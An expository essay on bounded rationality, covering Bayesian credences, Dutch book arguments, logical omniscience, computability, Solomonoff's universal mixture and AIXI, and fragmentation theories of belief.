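# Bounded rationality: what an agent believes in principle and what it can compute

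## Ideal reasoners and limited reasoners

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with limited information, time and computing power should form beliefs and make choices. The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term, held that one has to judge a decision relative to those limits. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) summarises this position, along with Simon's observation that real agents settle for options that are good enough.

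Most of the theory of rational belief describes what a reasoner with no limits would believe. Because this ideal has an exact mathematical form, one can say fairly precisely where and why a limited reasoner falls short of it.

### Credences, evidence and bets

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The dominant theory of credences, Bayesian epistemology, takes its name from Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* entry presents two norms as its core. The first is that credences should satisfy the axioms of probability:

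1. No credence is below 0.
2. A proposition that is true in every possibility has credence 1.
3. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

Suppose someone has rolled a die under a cup. An agent with credence 1/6 in each face satisfies all three axioms and has credence 1/3 in "five or six". An agent with 1/6 in five, 1/6 in six and 1/2 in "five or six" breaks the third axiom.

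The second norm, conditionalization, covers learning. When the agent receives evidence E, it sets its credence in every possibility that E rules out to 0 and multiplies its other credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The new credence in X is Cr(X and E) / Cr(E), where Cr stands for the old credences. If the agent learns that the die shows an even number, its credences in one, three and five fall to 0, and its credences in two, four and six rise from 1/6 to 1/3.

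The same rule explains why a theory gains so much credence when a surprising prediction comes true. Suppose a physicist in 1919 has credence 0.1 in a theory which entails that starlight bends by a certain amount near the Sun, 0.1 that the theory is false but the light bends by that amount anyway, and 0.8 that it does not. Observing the predicted bend reduces the 0.8 to zero and multiplies the other two credences by five, so credence in the theory rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

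An agent's prior is the set of credences it has before it receives the evidence in question. The two norms constrain the choice of prior very little. After seeing a hundred black ravens, an agent whose prior obeys the axioms may raise or lower its credence that the next raven will be black, depending on which prior it started with.

The best-known argument for obeying the probability axioms is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It assumes that an agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true. If the agent also has credence 0.30 in the proposition's negation, the two credences sum to 1.05 rather than 1, and the agent should be willing to pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is false. The two bets cost $105 in total and exactly one of them returns $100,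 so the agent loses $5 whatever happens. Bettors call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Any violation of the axioms exposes the agent to a sure loss of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* proves this general theorem axiom by axiom. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that credences that obey the axioms are safe from every Dutch book built from finitely many bets. De Finetti called such credences coherent.

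Conditionalization has its own Dutch book argument, in which the bets are placed at different times. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through an example with a sure loss of two cents, which can be reconstructed as follows. The agent has credence 0.2 in E and, supposing E, credence 0.5 in S, but would in fact move to 0.6 in S on learning E. A bookmaker sells the agent a ten-cent bet on E for two cents, and buys from the agent, for 50 cents, a one-dollar bet on S that is void unless E is true. If E is false, the agent loses two cents. If E is true, the agent wins eight cents on the first bet and now considers 60 cents a fair price for the bet on S. The bookmaker sells that bet back for 60 cents, so the agent loses ten cents on it and two cents overall.

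The argument works better as a consistency check than as advice about gambling, since an agent can refuse to bet or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit it. The agent in the first example values a guaranteed $100 at $105, which is wrong even if nobody ever offers the bets. The argument has a further problem for limited reasoners, because someone may have to know a very complicated logical truth to spot the sure loss.

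### Certainty of every logical truth

Logical omniscience is certainty of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one is certain of. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) recounts that the logician Jaakko Hintikka identified the problem in 1962 in formal systems for reasoning about knowledge. Anyone with coherent credences is logically omniscient. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so the second axiom gives it credence 1. If A implies B, then B is true in every possibility where A is true, and perhaps in others, so by the first and third axioms the credence in B cannot be lower than the credence in A. Anyone certain of A must therefore be certain of B, however long the proof that connects them.

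*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how odd this is with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, 1+1=2 implies it, as it implies every other truth of arithmetic, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure of it as of 1+1=2. If the claim is false, the agent must be equally sure that it is false. The axioms therefore forbid a credence of about 0.1, which most people would think sensible.

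The agent who says 0.1 has done nothing obviously foolish, since it may have credence 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits, and these sum to 1 as they should. But it is still open to a Dutch book. If the digit is 7, a bookmaker can pay the agent $10 for a bet that returns $100 on a 7, and the agent is certain to lose $90. This loss is certain only in the sense that arithmetic guarantees it. The bookmaker has to compute the digit to know which bet to buy, and an agent who had computed it would not have sold the bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts that an intermediate credence can be more reasonable here, because it reflects the agent's evidence.

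Some versions of the second axiom require certainty only of tautologies, the truths of propositional logic such as "it will rain or it will not". These versions do not cover the digit of pi, but they still require the agent to be certain of things that nobody could recognise as true in a lifetime, because a tautology can be arbitrarily long and complex.

An agent's ideal credence is the value that the definition of its beliefs fixes, whether or not anyone can compute it. Its working credence is the number it has reached and acts on. For the digit of pi, the ideal credence is 0 or 1, and the working credence of someone who has not done the calculation is about 0.1.

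Ideal and limited reasoners differ even in ordinary cases. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* describes an offer of £100 for giving the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that everyone accepts and takes two seconds to say, but hardly anyone would collect the money. The chapter also uses the example of chess, for which Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force a draw. Two logically omniscient players who cared only about the result would know which of these holds, so they would agree to a draw or one would resign before the first move. Mathematicians spent some 350 years with credences below 1 in Fermat's last theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n above 2, until Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. By the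 probability axioms, all those credences were incoherent, including those of the people who had weighed the evidence best.

These people needed only to think more, without observing anything new about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues separate the two kinds of ignorance by imagining a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Suppose an agent knows exactly which program the computer runs but not what it will output. A coin toss that the agent did not see may have set the input. This is empirical uncertainty, and no amount of thought will remove it. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and the agent has not had time to do the same. This is logical uncertainty, which more thinking could remove without any new observation. Most real uncertainty is a mixture of the two.

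Conditionalization describes how an agent should learn from new evidence, but not how it should learn a logical fact. In 1915 Albert Einstein worked out that general relativity entails an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured at least fifty years earlier. He rightly became more confident in the theory. But he had nothing to conditionalize on, because the data were old and the entailment was a logical fact that a coherent agent would have been certain of all along. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

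The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without becoming paradoxical. Ian Hacking took Savage's passage as the starting point of a 1967 paper and, like I. J. Good before him, responded by weakening the axioms.

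### Out of reach and out of budget

Savage's complaint is about the resources that reasoning requires. A limited reasoner can also fall short in a way that more resources would not fix, and the two limits are easy to confuse. An algorithm could compute some quantities only with more resources than the agent has, while other quantities cannot be computed by any algorithm. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction for evidence, between what an agent could observe in principle and what it has the resources to observe.

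The standard way to make "no algorithm" precise is to define an algorithm as a procedure that a Turing machine can carry out. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. For example, a machine that adds 1 to a binary number moves to the last digit, then works leftwards, turning each 1 into a 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it turns into a 1 before stopping. As far as anyone knows, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a laptop or a person with pencil and paper can calculate by rule.

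A quantity is computable if an algorithm can calculate it to any requested precision in finite time. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, by Lopez-Wild, gives the example of pi. Its decimals never end, so no machine can finish writing it down, but an algorithm can produce the first million. Lopez-Wild proposes studying agents whose credences are computable, while ignoring how much time and memory the computation takes. This isolates the limits that would remain however much time and memory an agent had.

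A computable problem can still take far too many steps to solve in practice. The usual dividing line between feasible and infeasible computation is polynomial time. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the length of its input. School multiplication meets this standard, since two three-digit numbers take nine single-digit products and two 300-digit numbers take 90,000. Checking a tautology by writing out every combination of true and false takes longer than polynomial time, because each additional proposition doubles the table. Fifty independent propositions have 1,125,899,906,842,624 combinations, and *Bounded Rationality* points out that an agent with credences about all fifty would have to store nearly that many numbers, unless it could exploit some pattern among them.

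Only some digits of pi are practical to compute. An ordinary laptop finds the 87,653rd in well under a second. The 10^100th digit is also computable in principle, and the question is short to write down, but with known methods the work grows at least in proportion to the digit's position, and 10^100 steps is far beyond any computer that anyone could build.

The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, is the founding example of a problem that no algorithm can solve. Consider a program that searches the digits of pi for a thousand 7s in a row and stops when it finds them. If there is such a run, the program will eventually find it, but if there is none, the program will run forever and watching it will never establish that. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single algorithm can correctly determine whether every program stops. If one could, we could write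 a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and then does the opposite of the result, stopping if the answer is "runs forever" and looping forever if the answer is "stops". The algorithm would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave.

Two intermediate grades lie between computable quantities and hopeless ones. A quantity is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can approach it from below but gives no bound on the remaining error. An example is the probability that a computer eventually stops when its program is generated by coin flips. An algorithm can run all programs side by side and add 2^-n to a running total whenever a program of n bits stops. After two 3-bit programs have stopped, the total is 1/4. When a 2-bit program stops, it becomes 1/2. The true probability is at least 1/2 and may be much higher, since nobody can tell which of the programs still running will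 stop later.

A quantity is limit computable if it is the limit of an algorithm's successive guesses, which may move up or down and carry no error bound. An example is the share of the same computer's halting probability that belongs to programs that print a 1. Suppose one of the two 3-bit programs printed a 1 and the other a 0, so the first guess is 1/2. If the 2-bit program printed a 0, the guess falls to 1/4. If another 2-bit program then stops after printing a 1, the guess returns to 1/2. The ratio can rise or fall even though its numerator and denominator never fall. Conditionalization divides one credence by another, so an agent whose prior is lower semicomputable will in general have updated credences whose successive guesses can also move both ways. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare the procedure to an "anytime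 algorithm", which one can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough, but one does not know whether it has.

Logical omniscience involves both shortfalls. An agent with enough computing time can work out any given digit of pi, but no agent with computable credences can be logically omniscient about everything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) states the result that no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. The proof resembles Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Coherence over a theory that can describe computations requires credence 1 in the actual output of any computation that finishes, a condition that *Inductive Coherence* (2016) takes as its starting point. Suppose an agent met this condition with computable credences. Write a program D that calculates, to within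 1/4, the agent's credence in "D prints 1", and then prints 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own text.) D always finishes. If it prints 0, the agent's credence in "D prints 1" should be 0, but the estimate shows that it is above 1/4. If D prints 1, that credence should be 1, but it is at most 3/4. Either way the agent is incoherent, however fast its computer is.

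How far an ideal agent's credences are from being computable depends on what the agent must be certain of. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that if the agent must be certain of every truth of arithmetic, no formula of arithmetic can define its credences, so they are not even limit computable. If it must be certain only of every theorem of a standard set of axioms, a limit-computable prior exists. It is built by going through all sentences in order and accepting each one unless it contradicts the axioms together with the sentences already accepted. Since a contradiction may take arbitrarily long to surface, an algorithm has to accept sentences provisionally and sometimes backtrack. The resulting credences are all 0 or 1, which no evidence can change, but a weighted average of several such priors has intermediate values and can learn.

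Researchers disagree about whether limit computability is any use to a limited reasoner. Leike and Hutter treat it as the least one should ask of an ideal, because an ordinary machine cannot approximate anything beyond it. Mercier and colleagues think it is too little. With a lower semicomputable value, one can at least say "the probability is at least this much", but a limit-computable value gives no such bound at any finite stage. For beings like us, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". They anticipate the reply that statisticians rely on long-run guarantees all the time, and answer that statisticians usually know something about how fast their estimates converge, while here nobody does. That seems the stronger consideration for an agent that has to stop and act on a number, because the algorithm will always supply a working credence but nothing in the procedure indicates how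 near it is to the ideal one.

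## Beliefs defined by a weighted mixture of all programs

The probability axioms and conditionalization allow an agent almost any prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for any problem that amounts to predicting the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. The agent gives some weight to every pattern that a computer program can produce, and more weight to patterns with shorter programs. The resulting prior, the universal mixture, has an exact definition and strong guarantees, but no algorithm can compute it.

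### A mixture of three hypotheses

Computing a mixture of a few hypotheses takes only arithmetic. Suppose an agent considers three hypotheses about the source of a sequence of bits and then observes 000.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of 000 | Weight × probability | Credence after 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 0.941 |
| Alternate 0 and 1, starting with 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
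| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.059 |

The mixture's probability for 000 is the sum of the fourth column, 17/32. Conditionalizing on 000 means dividing each entry in that column by the sum, which gives the last column. The next bit is certain to be 0 under the first hypothesis and has a 1/2 chance of being 0 under the coin hypothesis, so the agent's credence in another 0 is 0.941 × 1 + 0.059 × 0.5, or 0.971.

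This agent predicts badly if the sequence is all 1s. The first 1 eliminates every hypothesis except the fair coin, so after a million 1s the agent still has credence 1/2 that the next bit will be a 1. Conditionalization can only move credence among hypotheses that had some to begin with. Adding "always 1" to the list would fix this case but not 110110110..., and any list that someone writes out by hand will leave out other patterns.

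### All programs at once

Solomonoff's remedy was to include every pattern that a program can generate. The definition, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, uses a particular type of Turing machine. It reads its program one bit at a time, prints its output one bit at a time, and can never erase what it has printed. It is also universal, meaning that with a suitable program it can imitate any other machine of this type. The universal mixture M gives a string of bits x the value

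M(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. A program is minimal for x if no shorter initial part of it already makes the machine print x. Without this condition the sum would count every pointless extension of a program as a further program, and it would be infinite.

The same number is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when coin flips determine each bit of its program. Shorter programs get more weight because coin flips are more likely to produce them. The probability is 1/1,024 for a given 10-bit program and about one in a million for a given 20-bit program.

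Suppose exactly three minimal programs on a toy machine have output beginning with 000. A 3-bit program prints 0s forever. A 5-bit program prints 000 and then 1s forever. A 4-bit program prints 000 and then keeps computing forever without printing anything else. Then M(000) is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/16, or 7/32. Only the first program contributes to M(0000), which is 4/32, and only the second to M(0001), which is 1/32. So after 000 the mixture gives probability 4/7 to a 0 and 1/7 to a 1.

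These sum to 5/7. The missing 2/7 belongs to the program that stopped producing output. A universal machine always has such programs, so M is only a semimeasure, which is like a probability except that its values may sum to less than 1. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this exposes an agent to a Dutch book. In the toy case, the agent would sell a $100 bet on 0 for $57.14 and a $100 bet on 1 for $14.29, and lose $28.57 whichever bit came next.

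The missing share can be read as the agent's credence that the sequence will end. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that bits can encode any prediction problem, because they could then encode the end of the sequence too. The more common remedy is to normalise the mixture by rescaling the two values at each step so that they sum to 1. Solomonoff's method preserves their ratio, so 4/7 and 1/7 become 4/5 and 1/5. Other methods exist, and the choice of method is somewhat arbitrary. Normalising also makes the mixture harder to approximate, as the classification below shows.

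### Domination and the error bound

The case for the universal mixture depends mostly on a property called dominance. One prior dominates another if it assigns every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other assigns. The small mixture above dominates each of its three hypotheses, because it gives every string at least half the probability that "always 0" gives it and at least a quarter of the probability that each of the other two gives it.

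The universal mixture dominates every computable process, whether random, like a biased coin, or fixed, like the binary digits of pi. Suppose K bits of program make the machine simulate such a process, using the bits that follow as coin flips if needed. A random program starts with those K bits with probability 2^-K. So if the process produces x with probability μ(x), then M(x) is at least 2^-K × μ(x) for every string x, however long.

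If the process is a fixed sequence, M therefore never gives a true initial segment a probability below 2^-K. That probability is the product of M's one-step predictions, so it falls by at least half each time M gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less. This can happen at most K times in the whole infinite sequence.

The argument is a little harder for random processes, and is simplest with the normalised mixture. This mixture also dominates every computable process, because normalising never lowers the value of a string. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that the value never falls by induction on the string's length.

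1. By domination, the natural logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is at most K ln 2 for every x.
2. Average this logarithm over the strings that the process produces. Since μ(x) and M(x) are both products of one-step predictions, the average splits into a sum with one term for each prediction. Each term is a relative entropy, which measures how far the mixture's prediction is from the true probabilities.
3. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the squared error in the probability of a 1 is at most half the corresponding relative entropy.

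The expected total squared error over infinitely many predictions is therefore at most K ln 2 / 2, or about 34.7 for a process with a 100-bit program. Infinitely many squared errors can have a finite total only if the errors shrink towards zero, so with probability 1 the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

Solomonoff published a bound of this form in 1978. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) also cites a bound on the number of wrong guesses. If a forecaster who knows the true process makes E wrong guesses, one who uses the mixture makes at most E plus a number that grows like the square root of E.

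The bound limits the total squared error but not the error of any particular prediction. A total of 34.7 allows 138 predictions that are each off by 0.5, and they could come at any time. For example, a sequence of a trillion 0s followed by 1s forever has a short program, because "a trillion" is short to write. On any ordinary machine, the mixture would predict almost perfectly for a trillion bits and then give a very low probability to the first 1. This is consistent with the theorem, since a single prediction adds at most 1 to the total.

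An agent also cannot use the bound to tell how much error is still to come. The bound depends on K, the length of the shortest program for the process, which an agent trying to discover the process does not usually know. The agent would also need to know its past errors, which it could measure only by comparing its predictions with the true probabilities. And because the bound applies to the error averaged over what the process might produce, the error in an unlucky run can exceed it.

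All this assumes that the data come from a computable process. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the limits on computation that statisticians are. One version of the guarantee does not need the assumption. At each step, a forecaster receives a penalty equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so a probability of 1/2 adds one point and 1/8 adds three. By domination, the mixture's total penalty on any sequence is at most K points higher than that of a computable forecaster with a K-bit program. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach conceded that induction might fail but held that it would succeed if any method could. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the guarantee covers only computable methods and the mixture is not computable.

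Sterkenburg doubts the common claim that the universal mixture is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The reason is that convergence follows from domination, which requires only that every process has some positive weight. An agent could list the programs in any computable order, give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and still converge. The weights do affect the error bound for each process, but they cannot sum to more than 1, so favouring some processes means disfavouring others. The theorem gives no reason to think that simple processes are more common in the world.

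### Why no algorithm can compute the mixture

Suppose an algorithm could compute the mixture's predictions. Then a program could estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1, to within 0.1, print a 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and a 1 otherwise, and repeat this forever, bit by bit. Its output would be a diagonal sequence, one built to contradict a given forecaster's predictions. Hilary Putnam used the same construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

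The mixture gives each bit that the program prints a probability of at most 0.6, so it gives the first t bits a probability of at most 0.6^t. But the sequence has a program, so by domination the mixture never gives its initial segments a probability below 2^-K. If K is 500, these two bounds contradict each other by the 679th bit. So no such algorithm can exist, and the argument works for every universal machine, with or without normalising.

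The mixture is not hopelessly uncomputable, however. Leike and Hutter work out how close an algorithm can get to each version of it.

| Quantity | Classification |
|---|---|
| The mixture's value for a string, M(x) | Lower semicomputable |
| Its prediction for the next bit | Limit computable, but not lower semicomputable |
| The normalised mixture and its predictions | Limit computable, but not lower semicomputable |
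| The mixture without programs that fall silent | Not even limit computable, for at least one universal machine |

An algorithm can approach M(x) from below, just as it can the halting probability. A prediction is the ratio of two such values, so the algorithm's estimate of it can rise or fall. Suppose that on the toy machine the algorithm has found only the 3-bit and 5-bit programs printing 000. Its estimated probability of another 0 is 4/5, which falls to 4/7 when the 4-bit program prints its third 0.

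The normalised estimate stays at 4/5 because the 4-bit program has not printed a fourth bit. If that program printed a 1 after a trillion more steps, the normalised estimate would also fall to 4/7, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a silent program will print again. So an agent that normalises to avoid Dutch books gives up the one-sided guarantee that M(x) had. Sterkenburg asks why an agent that settles for limit computability would not simply mix all limit-computable probability measures instead.

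His proof that the predictions are not lower semicomputable, which Leike and Hutter adopt as simpler than their own, constructs another sequence that defeats a forecaster. If an algorithm could approach each prediction from below, we could use it to build this sequence. We start by feeding the mixture a run of 1s. Because an endless run of 1s is computable, the mixture must at some point give another 1 a probability above 1/2, and the algorithm will eventually confirm this. We then insert a 0, start a new run of 1s, and repeat. Every run ends after finitely many steps, so the whole sequence is computable. But it contains infinitely many 0s to which the mixture gave a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the convergence result.

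Leike and Hutter extend the analysis to AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI applies a mixture of this kind to environments that respond to its actions, and chooses the action with the highest expected total of discounted future rewards. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is not even limit computable. The difficulty comes from ties between actions. An algorithm can approach the value of each action in the limit. If one action is better, the estimates will eventually settle in the right order, but if two are exactly equal, the order may keep changing and the algorithm may never settle on a choice. An agent that accepts any action within a fixed margin of the best avoids this problem, and such nearly optimal versions of AIXI are limit computable. The proof that ties can put optimal behaviour beyond limit computation uses a specially constructed environment. For AIXI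 on every universal machine, they prove only the weaker result that it is not computable. AIXI is also too complex to appear in its own mixture of environments. Reflective oracles are meant to solve this problem. They are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that may consult the oracles themselves.

### The choice of machine

The definition of M refers to "the" universal machine, but there are infinitely many, and a program that is short on one may be long on another. Neth illustrates the problem with a sequence of ten 0s. In the programming language Python, a program that prints 0s forever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever takes several. On a "natural" machine of this kind, the mixture favours another 0. But someone could design a "gruesome" machine on which printing ten 0s and then 1s is a basic operation and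 printing 0s forever takes a long program. If the two programs have 10 and 40 bits on the natural machine, the first has about a billion times the weight of the second. Swap the lengths and the odds reverse. (The name alludes to Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to things that are green if observed before some date and blue otherwise.)

Defenders reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first reads an interpreter of some fixed length, say c bits. This adds at most c bits to a program's length, so each machine's mixture gives any data at least 2^-c times the probability that the other's does. The two mixtures therefore agree about which events have probability zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that when two agents agree about this, each is certain that the largest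 difference between their credences in any event will shrink to zero as they see the same data.

This answers a worry about permanent disagreement, provided "certain" means "with probability 1", because for any two universal mixtures there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Neth regards such exceptions as normal for Bayesian convergence theorems. He is more concerned that the answer fails for computable approximations to the mixture, which are not guaranteed to converge with one another.

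The reply helps much less when an agent has to predict now. If the true process has a 100-bit program on one machine and the other machine needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to run it, the limit on total squared error rises from 34.7 to about 381. The interpreter's length, c, can be arbitrarily large. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend the mixture in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, but they accept that for any sequence length fixed in advance, some universal machines assign whatever probabilities one chooses to sequences of that length. So the theory alone does not favour green over grue after ten green emeralds, or even ten billion.

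Ebtekar and colleagues offer a different defence that does not rely on the long run. They ask which forecasting methods an observer could obtain, and give up on finding an absolute notion of simplicity. Their machine has a second input tape containing all the information the observer already has, which they call the observer's information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a copy can specify it in a few words. Similarly, a sophisticated forecasting program has a short description on this machine if the observer can download it. Weighting programs by length then amounts to weighting them by accessibility. If the observer has a more suitable computer available, the tape also contains a description of that computer.

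They prove that a rival forecaster's total score can beat this version of the mixture by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the observer lacks, plus a constant. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would win easily, but nobody has the results needed to write it. They also prove that no short program can reliably generate such information from what the observer already has, even with random bits.

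This is a better answer than convergence for an agent with limited data, because the bound holds for every finite sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from it, that no realistic alternative would predict much better than the mixture, and do not claim that the mixture will predict accurately. The choice of machine also still matters somewhat, because the constant in the theorem depends on it, though they note that one can choose the machine to keep such constants small. If an observer's tape holds both a natural and a gruesome programming language, the machine still determines which has the shorter address. The difference may be only a few bits for an observer with a lot of background information, but a few bits can decide the prediction when there are only ten observations.

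## What it means to hold a belief one cannot compute

Suppose an agent chooses a machine and says that its beliefs are the mixture over that machine's programs. No algorithm can evaluate the mixture, so the agent will often have to act on a number other than the one the mixture gives. It is then unclear which of the two numbers is its belief.

### One program still running

A small change to the earlier mixture of three hypotheses shows the difficulty. An agent again gives a weight of 1/2 to "always 0" and 1/4 to a fair coin, but gives the remaining 1/4 to a program Q. It then observes 000. It has also been running Q, which has printed 000 and has not halted. After conditionalizing on 000, the agent has a credence of 0.64 in "always 0", 0.04 in the coin and 0.32 in Q. "Always 0" contributes 0.64 to the probability of another 0, and the coin contributes 0.02. Q contributes 0.32 if it prints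 a 0 next and nothing otherwise.

| What Q does next | Ideal credence in 0 | Ideal credence in 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prints 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Prints 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Never prints again | 0.66 | 0.02 |

The agent has all of Q's code, so the right row follows from what it knows, but it does not know which row that is. If it gives Q an even chance of printing a 0, its working credence is 0.82, the average of 0.98 and 0.66. The ideal credence is either 0.98 or 0.66.

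The ideal credence for this one program is trivially computable, because either "print 0.98" or "print 0.66" outputs it. But, as with the halting problem, no single algorithm gives the right answer for every Q.

"Its beliefs are the mixture" could mean at least three things:

1. The definition states what the agent already believes. Its credence is 0.98 or 0.66, and 0.82 is only an estimate of that credence.
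2. The definition states a standard that the agent has committed itself to. It believes 0.82, but its standard requires 0.98 or 0.66.
3. The definition is an observer's model of the agent, whose only belief about the next bit is 0.82.

### Beliefs the agent already has

Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that pays $100 if the next bit is 0. With a working credence of 0.82, the agent buys the bet at $75 and refuses it at $90, whatever Q does next. Now suppose the agent already believes what the mixture implies. If Q has stopped printing, the agent believes the bet is worth $66 but pays $75 for it. If Q is about to print a 0, the agent believes the bet is worth $98 but refuses to pay $90. The ideal credence explains neither choice. Since the agent's beliefs are perfect by definition on this supposition, its mistake can only be about what those beliefs are.

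Describing an agent's doubt about its own credence requires a second set of beliefs, separate from the mixture. If the agent gives even chances to its credence being 0.98 or 0.66, those even chances are themselves credences, and the mixture does not contain them. The mixture covers only bits, and any coherent extension of it to claims about Q would give "Q prints a 0 next" a credence of 0 or 1.

Still, people seem to believe things that they cannot bring to mind. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker built an account of logical ignorance on this idea, and Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* sets out the theory of belief behind it. On this theory, to believe something is, roughly, to be in a state that would normally carry the information that it is true, and to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The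 content of a belief is a set of possible worlds. Every mathematical truth holds in all possible worlds, so there is only one such truth to believe, and everybody believes it. Someone who wonders whether 5,801 is prime is ignorant about language, because they do not know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses that one truth. Likewise, the agent's doubt about Q would be a doubt about whether the sentence "Q prints a 0 next" is true.

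Stalnaker saw that this was not enough. A logic student may know that each axiom of a system expresses a necessary truth and that the rules of inference lead from necessary truths only to other necessary truths. It follows that every theorem expresses a necessary truth, so the student should know this about every theorem, but no student does. Stalnaker therefore allowed a mind to have several belief states at once. Each state is consistent and contains all its own consequences, but different states guide action in different situations. If the student has the axioms in one state and the rules in another, the theorems may be in neither, and deduction consists of combining the two states.

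### Information for one task and not another

In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), Elga and Rayo develop this into a general way of describing people with imperfect access to what they know. Their character Jack cannot say who lives in apartment 23-H. But if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. Whether we say that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H or that he doesn't, we mispredict one of his responses. Elga and Rayo instead describe him with an access table, which lists situations and the information available to him in each.

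In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) give each row of the table its own coherent probability function, and a rational person maximises expected utility using the row for the current situation. They need several functions because a single one cannot respect only the obvious entailments. If A obviously entails B and B obviously entails C, a function that makes B at least as probable as A, and C at least as probable as B, must also make C at least as probable as A. A long enough chain of obvious steps leads to a conclusion that is not obvious, so the function must respect that entailment too.

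In a case that motivates the theory, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has left the answer on a note nearby. Standard decision theory treats Watson as already certain of the answer, so it implies that he should not make the small effort of looking at the note. The agent with program Q is in a similar position. If the bet on 0 costs $90, the agent should be willing to pay up to $4 to learn what Q does next, since there is an even chance it will learn that the bet is worth $98. An agent that already had the ideal credence would pay nothing.

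Elga and Rayo treat thinking as a series of choices about what to attend to. Each step makes a few logical facts obvious, and the thinker conditionalizes every row of the table on them. In a second story, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a complicated sentence is true. He works through the sentence piece by piece, finds that it is a contradiction, and declines the bet.

For the agent with program Q, the row for betting now would give 0.82, and a row for betting after Q's next output would give 0.98 or 0.66. These rows alone do not show that the agent believes the ideal value. Elga and Rayo deny that a person believes whatever some row makes probable. Someone stuck on a crossword clue for a word ending in "mt" may be in a situation whose row gives a low probability to "dreamt" being an English word with that spelling, yet not doubt that it is one. They would ascribe a set of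 beliefs to a person only if it predicts roughly the same behaviour as the whole table. One could perhaps argue that the agent already believes 0.98 if Q would print a 0 after another second of computing, but if that would take a trillion years, almost nothing the agent does fits that description.

### Too much knowledge within each fragment

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that dividing the mind into fragments does not remove the problem. They grant both parts of Stalnaker's strategy and consider one belief state, or fragment, in which someone knows a few premises and the rules of inference needed to derive a conclusion from them. The premises and rules are true in every world compatible with the fragment, so each successive step of the proof is true in all those worlds too. The person therefore knows the conclusion in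 that fragment, however long the proof is.

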